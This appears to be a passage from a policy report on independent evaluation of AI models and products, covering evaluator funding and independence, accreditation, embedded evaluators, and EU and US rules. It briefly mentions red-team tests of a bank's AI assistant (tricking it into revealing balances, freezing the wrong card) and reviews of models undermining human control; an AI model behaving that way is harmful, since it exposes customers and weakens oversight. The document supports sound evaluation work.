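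People disagree about who should be protected, and for what. Longpre wants reports from users and journalists as well as researchers, which is a reason to protect anyone who acts responsibly. Brundage and colleagues prefer "targeted" safe harbors that apply only if auditors follow established good practice and don't leave a liability gap. For example, if a tester carelessly published a thousand customers' balances while proving that the assistant leaks them, those customers would still need someone to hold responsible.

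The narrower version is right about careless harm, but a rule that protected only professional auditors would exclude most of the people Longpre hopes to hear from. Protection could instead depend on what the tester did. A researcher could open two accounts of her own at the bank and try to read one from the other. If she succeeded, she would have proved a leak without exposing anyone else. If she then stopped, told the bank privately and gave it time to fix the fault, there would be little reason to require a professional qualification. A customer who finds a fault by accident and reports it shouldn't have to meet any special conditions.

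Some limits are outside a company's control. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who obtained them while testing whether a model's filter works, and a developer can't waive the criminal law. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave reporters guidance on such material. Companies can't make promises for one another either. If the bank agrees not to sue a researcher but its assistant runs on another company's model, she would need that company's permission too, because it can still close her account or take action under its own terms.

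## Who should accredit, assign and pay the evaluators?

An evaluator's findings are easier to trust when the tested company neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial in India, where pollution auditors became far more honest once they were no longer hired by the factories they audited. In most AI evaluation in late 2026, the developer still chooses the evaluator. Several groups have proposed alternatives, but mainly for a handful of frontier developers, and a scheme for thousands of product makers would have to work differently.

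### When the tested company pays

A company that pays its evaluator can hire a different one next time. This can affect the results even if nobody suggests anything dishonest. An evaluator who wants to keep a client may accept a narrow scope, stop looking early or describe a serious fault in mild words.

The temptation to be lenient depends on how much other income the evaluator could lose. Suppose an evaluator charges the bank $20,000 per test, four times a year, and has 99 other clients on the same terms. A lenient report protects the $80,000 a year that the bank pays. If an overseer would withdraw the evaluator's accreditation for a false report, the evaluator also risks its whole income of $8 million a year, so its expected loss exceeds $80,000 if the chance of discovery is above 1%. An evaluator with only two such clients risks $160,000, and the chance of discovery would have to be above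 50% to deter it. An accreditor therefore has a reason to limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client, and to check small evaluators more often.

Frontier evaluation has no such overseer yet. In September 2026, leading developers promised in a White House accord to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

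Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows that an evaluator can have financial ties to a developer beyond its fee. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture probably doesn't depend on the fee, since even the full $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also builds its clients' systems on Claude, which gives it reasons not to publish bad news about Claude.

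Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, and says it is paying because neither exists. Its own policy proposals go further and might disqualify Accenture. The Decoder reports that they would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would create a rating and assignment system to stop developers from picking the most lenient one.

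Evaluators that refuse developers' fees can still have other ties to them. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, only free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as donations without conditions, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donors can't edit a report, but a damaging one could make some of them poorer. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. This rule addresses individual conflicts of interest better than it addresses the organisation's need for donations.

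### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. For two years, about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, followed new rules:

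1. A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements, a step called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

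The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

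The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters. This is the more important result for AI, because an honest report is of little use if the company ignores it.

#### How far the result transfers

The conflict of interest is the same in AI, but back-checks may be easier. An engineer who returns later can't measure the same smoke again, whereas a second evaluator can send the bank's assistant the same 300 prompts for a few dollars. The answers will vary a little, but large discrepancies would stand out. Suppose the first evaluator reports no leaks in 300 conversations and the second finds nine. If the true leak rate was the same in both tests, the chance that all nine leaks would fall in the second is only about 1 in 500.

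Rerunning a protocol doesn't reveal whether the evaluator chose good questions, though. An evaluator who wants to please a client can ask easy ones and report the answers truthfully, so back-checks in AI would need some new tests by people who hadn't seen the first report. Back-checks would work best for questions with clear answers, such as whether the assistant quotes the right overdraft fee, and worst for questions on which experts disagree, such as how likely a model is to undermine human control.

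Enforcement is a bigger difference. Gujarat's regulator made the audits compulsory and could close a factory that polluted too much, whereas a bank that volunteers for a test can ignore the result or stop volunteering. Random assignment might still make reports on AI products more honest, but the Gujarat trial gives little reason to expect safer products unless a regulator, insurer or customer acts on those reports.

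The trial also tested its changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. A scheme that adopted only the cheapest change would have much weaker evidence behind it. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

### Five designs compared

Proposals for AI evaluation divide these powers in different ways. The table shows how each design would most naturally work, although individual versions differ.

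| Design | Who sets the standard | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results | How it handles volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors with a public overseer | The overseer, with government approval | The company, under terms that limit shopping around | The company, until something better exists | The company's board sees everything and the public sees a summary | The overseer checks the auditors and a sample of their work |
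| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies, through pooled fees | Whoever the clearinghouse's rules name | Accredits more firms and matches them centrally |
| Licensed verifiers | Government sets the outcomes and verifiers choose the tests | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Buyers see a pass and the company sees the details | Competing firms grow with demand |
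| Non-profit test body | The test body | The test body, which also picks the products | Governments, consumer groups, donors and sometimes manufacturers | Everyone | Tests only the most important products |
| Government testing | A government agency | The agency | Taxpayers | The agency and the company, and sometimes the public | Stops at the agency's budget, unless it authorises private laboratories |

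The overseer, the clearinghouse and government testing are meant mainly for developers of powerful models. Licensed verifiers could cover both models and products. Only the non-profit test body originated in a mass market, and it has never tried to test every product there.

### Private auditors with a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues propose letting private auditors, commercial and non-profit, examine frontier developers. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. Developers would continue to pay for their audits for now, but the paper calls for urgent exploration of other ways to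 fund them.

It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, while relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
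| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator may see and could be adapted to products quite easily. A report on the bank's assistant might state whether the evaluator queried the live assistant or relied on logs the bank had selected, which a plain "pass" would not show.

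The model for the overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. The law that created the board banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. It also gave the board the power to set standards, inspect audit firms and punish them, and funded the board through a fee on public companies.

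The board oversees a large number of audits by inspecting the firms that do them. It visits the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and examines a selection of their audits each time. If 20 evaluators covered the AI products of 100,000 makers, an overseer could inspect the evaluators in the same way and would not need to visit the makers.

But companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and the quality of the work is mixed. Inspectors found that the auditor had collected too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board often picks risky audits to inspect, so these rates overstate how common the problem is across all audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, an AI overseer shouldn't assume that evaluators will be careful just because it exists.

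### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors under government supervision would be better than testing by an agency.

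That argument only partly supports the design, because political pressure on agencies could also reach a federal clearinghouse. Whoever controls the assignments could send the strictest auditor to an unpopular company. Assigning auditors at random from all who are qualified, and publishing the method in advance, would make this harder.

Pooled payment for inspection is an old idea. A plan in Tech Policy Press to fund independent assessments of general-purpose AI was inspired by the inspection of German steam boilers. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify products from cars to medical devices. Boiler owners had a strong reason to pay because their own boilers might explode. The harm from an AI product often falls on its users or strangers instead, so its maker has less reason to join a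 pool voluntarily.

The opt-in fee is therefore the weak point, because the companies with the most to hide can stay out, and the rest then pay for a system that misses the worst products. Opting in would have to give companies something valuable, such as legal protection or access to large customers.

### Licensed verifiers and the danger of easy certificates

Under a third proposal, the government would set the outcomes an AI system must achieve and license independent verification organisations to check whether it achieves them. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which campaigns for this model, describes a competitive market in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. The market could grow quickly, because a new verifier can enter without waiting for an agency to hire staff, and specialists could compete to test the AI systems used in banks,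 hospitals or schools.

The competition could also lower standards. If a company can choose any licensed verifier, one that finds fewer faults may win more business. The government would then have to notice this and withdraw the verifier's licence. Broad outcomes such as "customers' data stay private" give each verifier a lot of room to choose an easy test.

Product-testing laboratories show that this arrangement can work under closer control. Since 2008, makers of most children's products sold in the US have needed test results from a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, but an accreditation body first checks the laboratory's methods, equipment and staff. A toy maker can also rely on a paint supplier's test instead of retesting the paint on every toy. An AI scheme could allow something similar for results from a base model,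 but as the evidence on refusal rates showed, an AI component can behave very differently once it is inside a product, which is mostly not true of paint.

Website certification is a closer parallel to AI product evaluation, and it shows what can go wrong at high volume. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to thousands of websites and promised to recheck each site every year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, it skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and 2013. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, so it attracted the sites that most needed to look respectable. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements was a modest sign of trustworthiness, so the problem was weak checking more than the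 use of seals.

Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances, used to approve products on the manufacturers' word. In 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office applied for labels for 20 products that didn't exist and got 15, including one for a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme has since required tests in accredited laboratories. An AI certifier could test itself in the same way by secretly submitting products with known faults.

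### Test bodies that need no permission

Euro NCAP tests cars without waiting for manufacturers to volunteer. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it. It often buys its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one. Manufacturers can also pay for tests of their own cars, but they can't choose the test, and Euro NCAP publishes every rating.

This independence helped Euro NCAP withstand early opposition. In 1997 manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but the Volvo S40 did so within months. The ratings also correlated with injury risk in real crashes. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) compared cars that had crashed into each other. The risk of serious injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars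 or no rating. Nobody has comparable evidence for an AI safety rating.

An AI version of a crash-test body could subscribe to popular products under ordinary names and publish what it finds. It would need no contract with product makers, and they would struggle to prepare for its tests. It couldn't easily test tools that only a company's staff can use, and some providers' terms forbid this kind of testing. Testing would also be less economical than it is for cars, because one crash rating applies to hundreds of thousands of nearly identical vehicles, while the bank's assistant is the only one of its kind. This approach suits products that many people buy off the shelf.

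Government testers have the opposite strengths. Third Way, a US policy organisation, treats testing through CAISI as one of the two strongest routes to mandatory vetting of frontier models, alongside licensed verifiers. It notes that some agencies hold classified information that could affect whether a model is safe to release. Testers may need that information for a question about how a terrorist group makes weapons, but assigning an agency's few specialists to questions about overdraft fees, which don't require it, would be a poor use of their time.

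An agency can get more models evaluated by authorising private firms to test them. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that CAISI's predecessor chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two planned to develop the tests together and open them to companies of all sizes. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which made a model developer part-owner of the government's first authorised evaluator. An accreditor has to keep checking an evaluator's independence after approving it, and a change of ownership should trigger a new review.

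### From a few developers to thousands of products

A scheme for products would probably combine parts of these designs. An overseer would accredit evaluators and recheck a sample of their work, and a clearinghouse would assign them to the riskier products. Government specialists would concentrate on base models. The remaining products would get only an automated test with a published protocol.

Assigning evaluators would be harder than it is for five frontier developers. The bank needs an evaluator who understands banking rules, reads Thai and doesn't work for a rival, and perhaps only four accredited firms would qualify. Software could draw one at random in seconds, but a new draw for every test would lose what the last evaluator had learned about the assistant. The clearinghouse could instead keep the same firm for two or three years and then switch to another.

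Pooled fees need not be large. If 1,000 products each needed four tests a year, the total cost would be between $9 million and $140 million a year, assuming the hours typical of Singapore's pilot and the consultancies' hourly rates.

| How the scheme divides the cost | Fee per product per year |
|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 tested products pay | $9,000–$140,000 |
| All 100,000 products pay equally | $90–$1,400 |

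Most businesses can afford the equal fee, but it makes a business with a harmless email tool help pay for the bank's evaluation. A fee that rises with risk and the number of users would be fairer. Rechecking 10% of the tests would add about 10% to the cost and employ 11 to 23 people full-time, far fewer than a public agency would need to do all the tests itself.

Someone also has to decide which harms the tests cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators at random and pays them centrally wouldn't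 fix this, because an honest evaluator who checks only whether the bank's assistant swears at customers would still miss more important harms. Customers and consumer groups should have a say in the standard, because companies and professional evaluators both benefit from one that is easy to meet.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

The most prominent proposal of 2026 would give evaluators more access but still let developers choose them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

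Apollo Research supports embedding evaluators in companies partly because many risks depend on what surrounds a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model. An evaluator who only queries the model through an API would not learn whether it does. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access, and the objections mostly concern what they can do with that access.

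#### Will they stay independent?

The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks and make friends, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges (2026) thinks capture has already happened, writing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Curi (2026) adds in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the appointment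 came after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a frontier developer would leave very few evaluators who understand frontier models, at least for the next few years. But disclosing a tie doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Rotating staff, setting an end date for each posting and having a second organisation review the conclusions would all help, and none of these measures would require a new law.

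#### Who can send them away?

Gyges also objects to the comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This is the strongest objection to a voluntary scheme. Amodei has since partly addressed it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If a law required the access, a developer couldn't simply withdraw it after a bad report.

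Legal authority wouldn't be enough either. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they supervised, even though the banks couldn't remove them.

#### Who decides what the public learns?

Amodei's plan lets evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. The company may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to become a political and commercial question.

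According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. One person with knowledge of past dealings said a developer's most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The developers' worry is reasonable, since an evaluator who knows how one company trains its models could help a competitor. But one safeguard under discussion, barring evaluators embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another, would further limit an already small workforce.

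METR's experience with Anthropic in autumn 2026 was mixed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led METR to change only some wording and details of method. Two weeks later, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic, this time with the right to say that something was missing. Anthropic said it had removed the evidence to keep rivals from using it to catch up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

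The right to reveal that a redaction exists is an improvement because it tells readers when to be cautious, but it doesn't let them judge whether the redaction was justified. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full version in confidence and say publicly whether the redactions made the published version misleading.

#### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, and that she mainly needs to talk to people. METR's team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A review like METR's is hard to repeat because another team can't easily rerun an interview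 or see the redacted data.

Embedding also uses a lot of expert time. Bot Mutiny puts METR's assessment at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. The same hours would cover 11 to 22 product tests of the usual length in Singapore's pilot. Embedding may be worth that time at a developer whose models are used in thousands of products, but nobody could embed a team at every bank.

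### Training and accrediting enough evaluators

All these designs need more evaluators than exist. In 2024, NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported that demand for experts in responsible AI substantially exceeded supply, and called for more training in subjects such as applied statistics. Such training will help only slowly, since someone who starts a degree in 2027 may not lead an evaluation until well into the 2030s.

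Splitting the work would help sooner. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one can't be audited. For a frontier developer, that means a large group of rare specialists. The bank's assistant needs a smaller team: a compliance officer who knows the rules on investment advice, a security tester, a Thai speaker and someone who understands statistics. Only the person who understands statistics has to know much about evaluating AI, and that person could work with several teams at once.

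Accountants could supply some of the other evaluators. Desai argues that an assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check evidence and internal controls. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, now has a joint offering with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. It pairs AIUC-1's technical tests of AI agents with SOC 2, a widely used examination of how a company protects data. Many software companies already buy SOC 2 reports every year, so the joint offering could reach more products than any frontier evaluator. But many of its reports could come from people who have never tried to break a model's safeguards.

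Accreditation should therefore cover particular kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers and specialty endorsements. A firm might qualify to test customer-service assistants but not medical tools, or to run a standard protocol but not to design one. The UK government has been cautious about accrediting whole firms while technical standards are still immature. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) instead starts with a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do the work, and adds an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

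Strict entry rules can also drive small evaluators out. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing US public companies between 2001 and 2008, as the post-Enron rules took effect. The firms that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have got better audits afterwards. But losing small firms could do more harm in AI evaluation, which is newer than accounting and has fewer firms. Its small entrants include non-profits that invented some of the best tests and local firms that work in languages the large ones ignore.

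The accreditor can set a high standard without making it expensive to meet. Most of the expensive requirements, such as years of past engagements or a large compliance department, are only indirect signs of competence. Accredited laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which several laboratories receive the same sample and compare their results. An AI accreditor could send each applicant ten copies of a bank's AI assistant, six of them with planted faults, and see which faults the applicant finds. A three-person firm could take that test in a few weeks. The accreditor could repeat the test every year with new faults and require all firms to pass it, including large consultancies.

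## What do laws and buyers require so far?

As of December 2026, a company in the EU or the US can launch most AI products without an outside test. The laws and official promises that call for outside evaluation mostly apply to the few companies that train frontier models. For ordinary products, demand for outside evaluation comes mainly from voluntary certification programs, large customers and insurers, and is probably still small.

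| Source of demand | Whom it reaches | What an outsider has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers of many products | Assess some biometric systems and some regulated goods | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful models | Evaluate the model, with two exceptions | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Audit the developer every year | Enacted in 2026 |
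| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluators | Meet state standards and register | Enacted in 2026 |
| New York City's hiring law | Employers that use AI hiring tools | Audit each tool for bias every year | In force since 2023 |
| White House accord | Six large AI companies | Check the company's safety controls | Voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | Companies with AI agents | Test the agent every quarter | Voluntary |
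| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Audit how the organisation manages AI | Voluntary |

### Which products the EU lets companies assess themselves

The EU's AI Act covers products as well as models. Before a company sells a high-risk AI product, the product must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it and its documentation against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, security and human oversight. Most companies may do the assessment themselves under the European Commission's *Article 43*.

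| Type of product | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems, such as some face recognition | The company, if it has fully applied EU-approved standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The company | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated goods, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on those goods names, which may be the company | 2 August 2028 |
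| Most other AI products | Nobody | No date |

A company that assesses its own product checks its quality management and technical documents, then declares that the product complies. An outside assessor, called a notified body, audits the quality management and examines the same documents. It can demand more tests and run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it, but it doesn't have to try the product as a customer would. The company can usually choose its notified body, so a lenient one could attract more business. The main exception is for systems used by police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, where a public authority acts as the notified body.

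The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. That is a reasonable excuse for the delay, since assessors would have few definite criteria without standards. But it means the EU will have almost no experience of these assessments before 2028.

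The standards also affect how much work outside assessors will get. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI to such a product keeps that option only if it also follows standards that cover all of the AI requirements. Late or incomplete standards would therefore send more companies to notified bodies, which may not have enough AI specialists. To relieve any shortage, the amendment lets bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, if they apply for separate AI approval by 28 January 2028.

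The bank's assistant isn't on the Act's high-risk list, even though freezing a card could harm a customer, because the list is based on what a product is for and doesn't include customer service. If the bank used the assistant to decide who was creditworthy, it would normally become high-risk, though the bank could still do the assessment itself. A company can also conclude that a product on the list poses no significant risk. It then has to document its reasons and register the product in an EU database, and the authorities may ask to see those reasons.

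#### Changes to a product

The Act requires a new assessment after a high-risk product is substantially modified. Few other laws specify when a product must be retested. For products that keep learning after release, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

Products already on the market when the rules start to apply get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. A lift may keep the same design for years, but many AI products change every few months. If a new base model counts as a significant change, most products built on rented models will quickly lose the grace period. If it doesn't, a company could replace the part that most affects its product's behaviour and still avoid an assessment.

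#### Getting information from the developer

The Act also helps some product makers get information that only the base model's developer holds. The maker of a high-risk product and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk product, the original provider must share documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But the provider can avoid this second duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

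These duties could be more useful to evaluators than the assessments. A hiring company that knew how its base model had failed in earlier tests would know what to test first. The bank has no right to this information because its assistant isn't high-risk, so it has to negotiate for it.

### Outside evaluation of the most powerful models

Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for more outside testing than the Act does, but only from developers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) explicitly excludes AI systems, the Act's term for products.

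According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign this chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

Both exceptions could cover many models. Whether two models are similarly safe depends partly on their benchmark scores, which are hard to compare when developers run the same test in different ways. With only a few hundred specialists in the field, a developer could also truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available. A shortage of evaluators would then reduce the testing that the code requires, and with it the demand that might lead evaluators to hire and train more people.

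### American state laws and a federal draft

Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them in detail, though the coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on some of them.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 directly requires audits. Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, and the law covers what the auditor may see, how long the records are kept and what becomes public. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually. The yearly audits should create steady work for auditors, but only at a handful of companies.

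California has started with the auditors instead. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law requires the bank to buy an audit. The ban could still affect product testing, depending on how broadly the state interprets "AI audit". A broad reading would give buyers some protection from unqualified firms, but it might also apply to a university team or a three-person company that tests chatbots in Thai.

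Virginia has so far required only a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license verifiers, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The June text is a discussion draft, and it doesn't seem to have become law. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before the next one meets in January 2027 will have to start again. The verification part is in a title on governing frontier AI, so it too is aimed more at powerful models than at products like the bank's assistant.

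### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
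2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

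The companies agreed on dates only in December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they promised to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then.

An auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for the standards that the company is supposed to meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could therefore keep its December promise just by signing a contract.

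Desai warns that because the accord doesn't define an independent auditor, a firm might judge controls it had helped to design. She also warns that customers could mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. The second problem matters more to the bank. The auditor reports to the developer's board, so the bank may see only an announcement that the developer passed, without learning which controls the auditor examined or whether they affect the model it rents.

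The government also reviews frontier models itself. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished a framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August, as a June executive order required, but wouldn't say whether they would publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy organisations asked on 9 September for the framework to be released. If it stays confidential, a company that buys a reviewed model can't know what the review covered.

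### Two certificates a product maker can buy

#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer than any of these laws to testing what matters in the bank's assistant. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded to insure and certify AI agents. The standard's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

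Some requirements concern the company, such as having a plan for when the agent fails. Others need technical tests by outsiders. The 2025 version of the standard called for third-party tests in five areas, each of which matches something that could go wrong at the bank:

- **Attacks:** a stranger tricks the assistant into revealing a balance.
- **Harmful answers:** the assistant explains how to commit fraud.
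- **Answers outside the agent's purpose:** the assistant recommends an investment.
- **Invented facts:** the assistant quotes a fee that doesn't exist.
- **Unsafe use of tools:** the assistant freezes the wrong card.

An independent assessor reviews the evidence, and the company has to repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep its certificate. The tests apply to the finished agent, not just to its base model.

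AIUC's main answer to the fear that certificates will be too easy to get is the link to insurance. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to demand strict tests, and can charge less for products that do well. Fire insurers had a similar motive when they helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical goods in Chicago in the 1890s.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on who pays the claims. AIUC benefits when more companies buy certificates, and it would have less to lose from a weak test if other insurers covered most of the losses. Insurers also need past claims to set accurate prices, and AI agents haven't been in use long enough to produce many. Until they do, a lower premium may reflect a guess about which tests matter.

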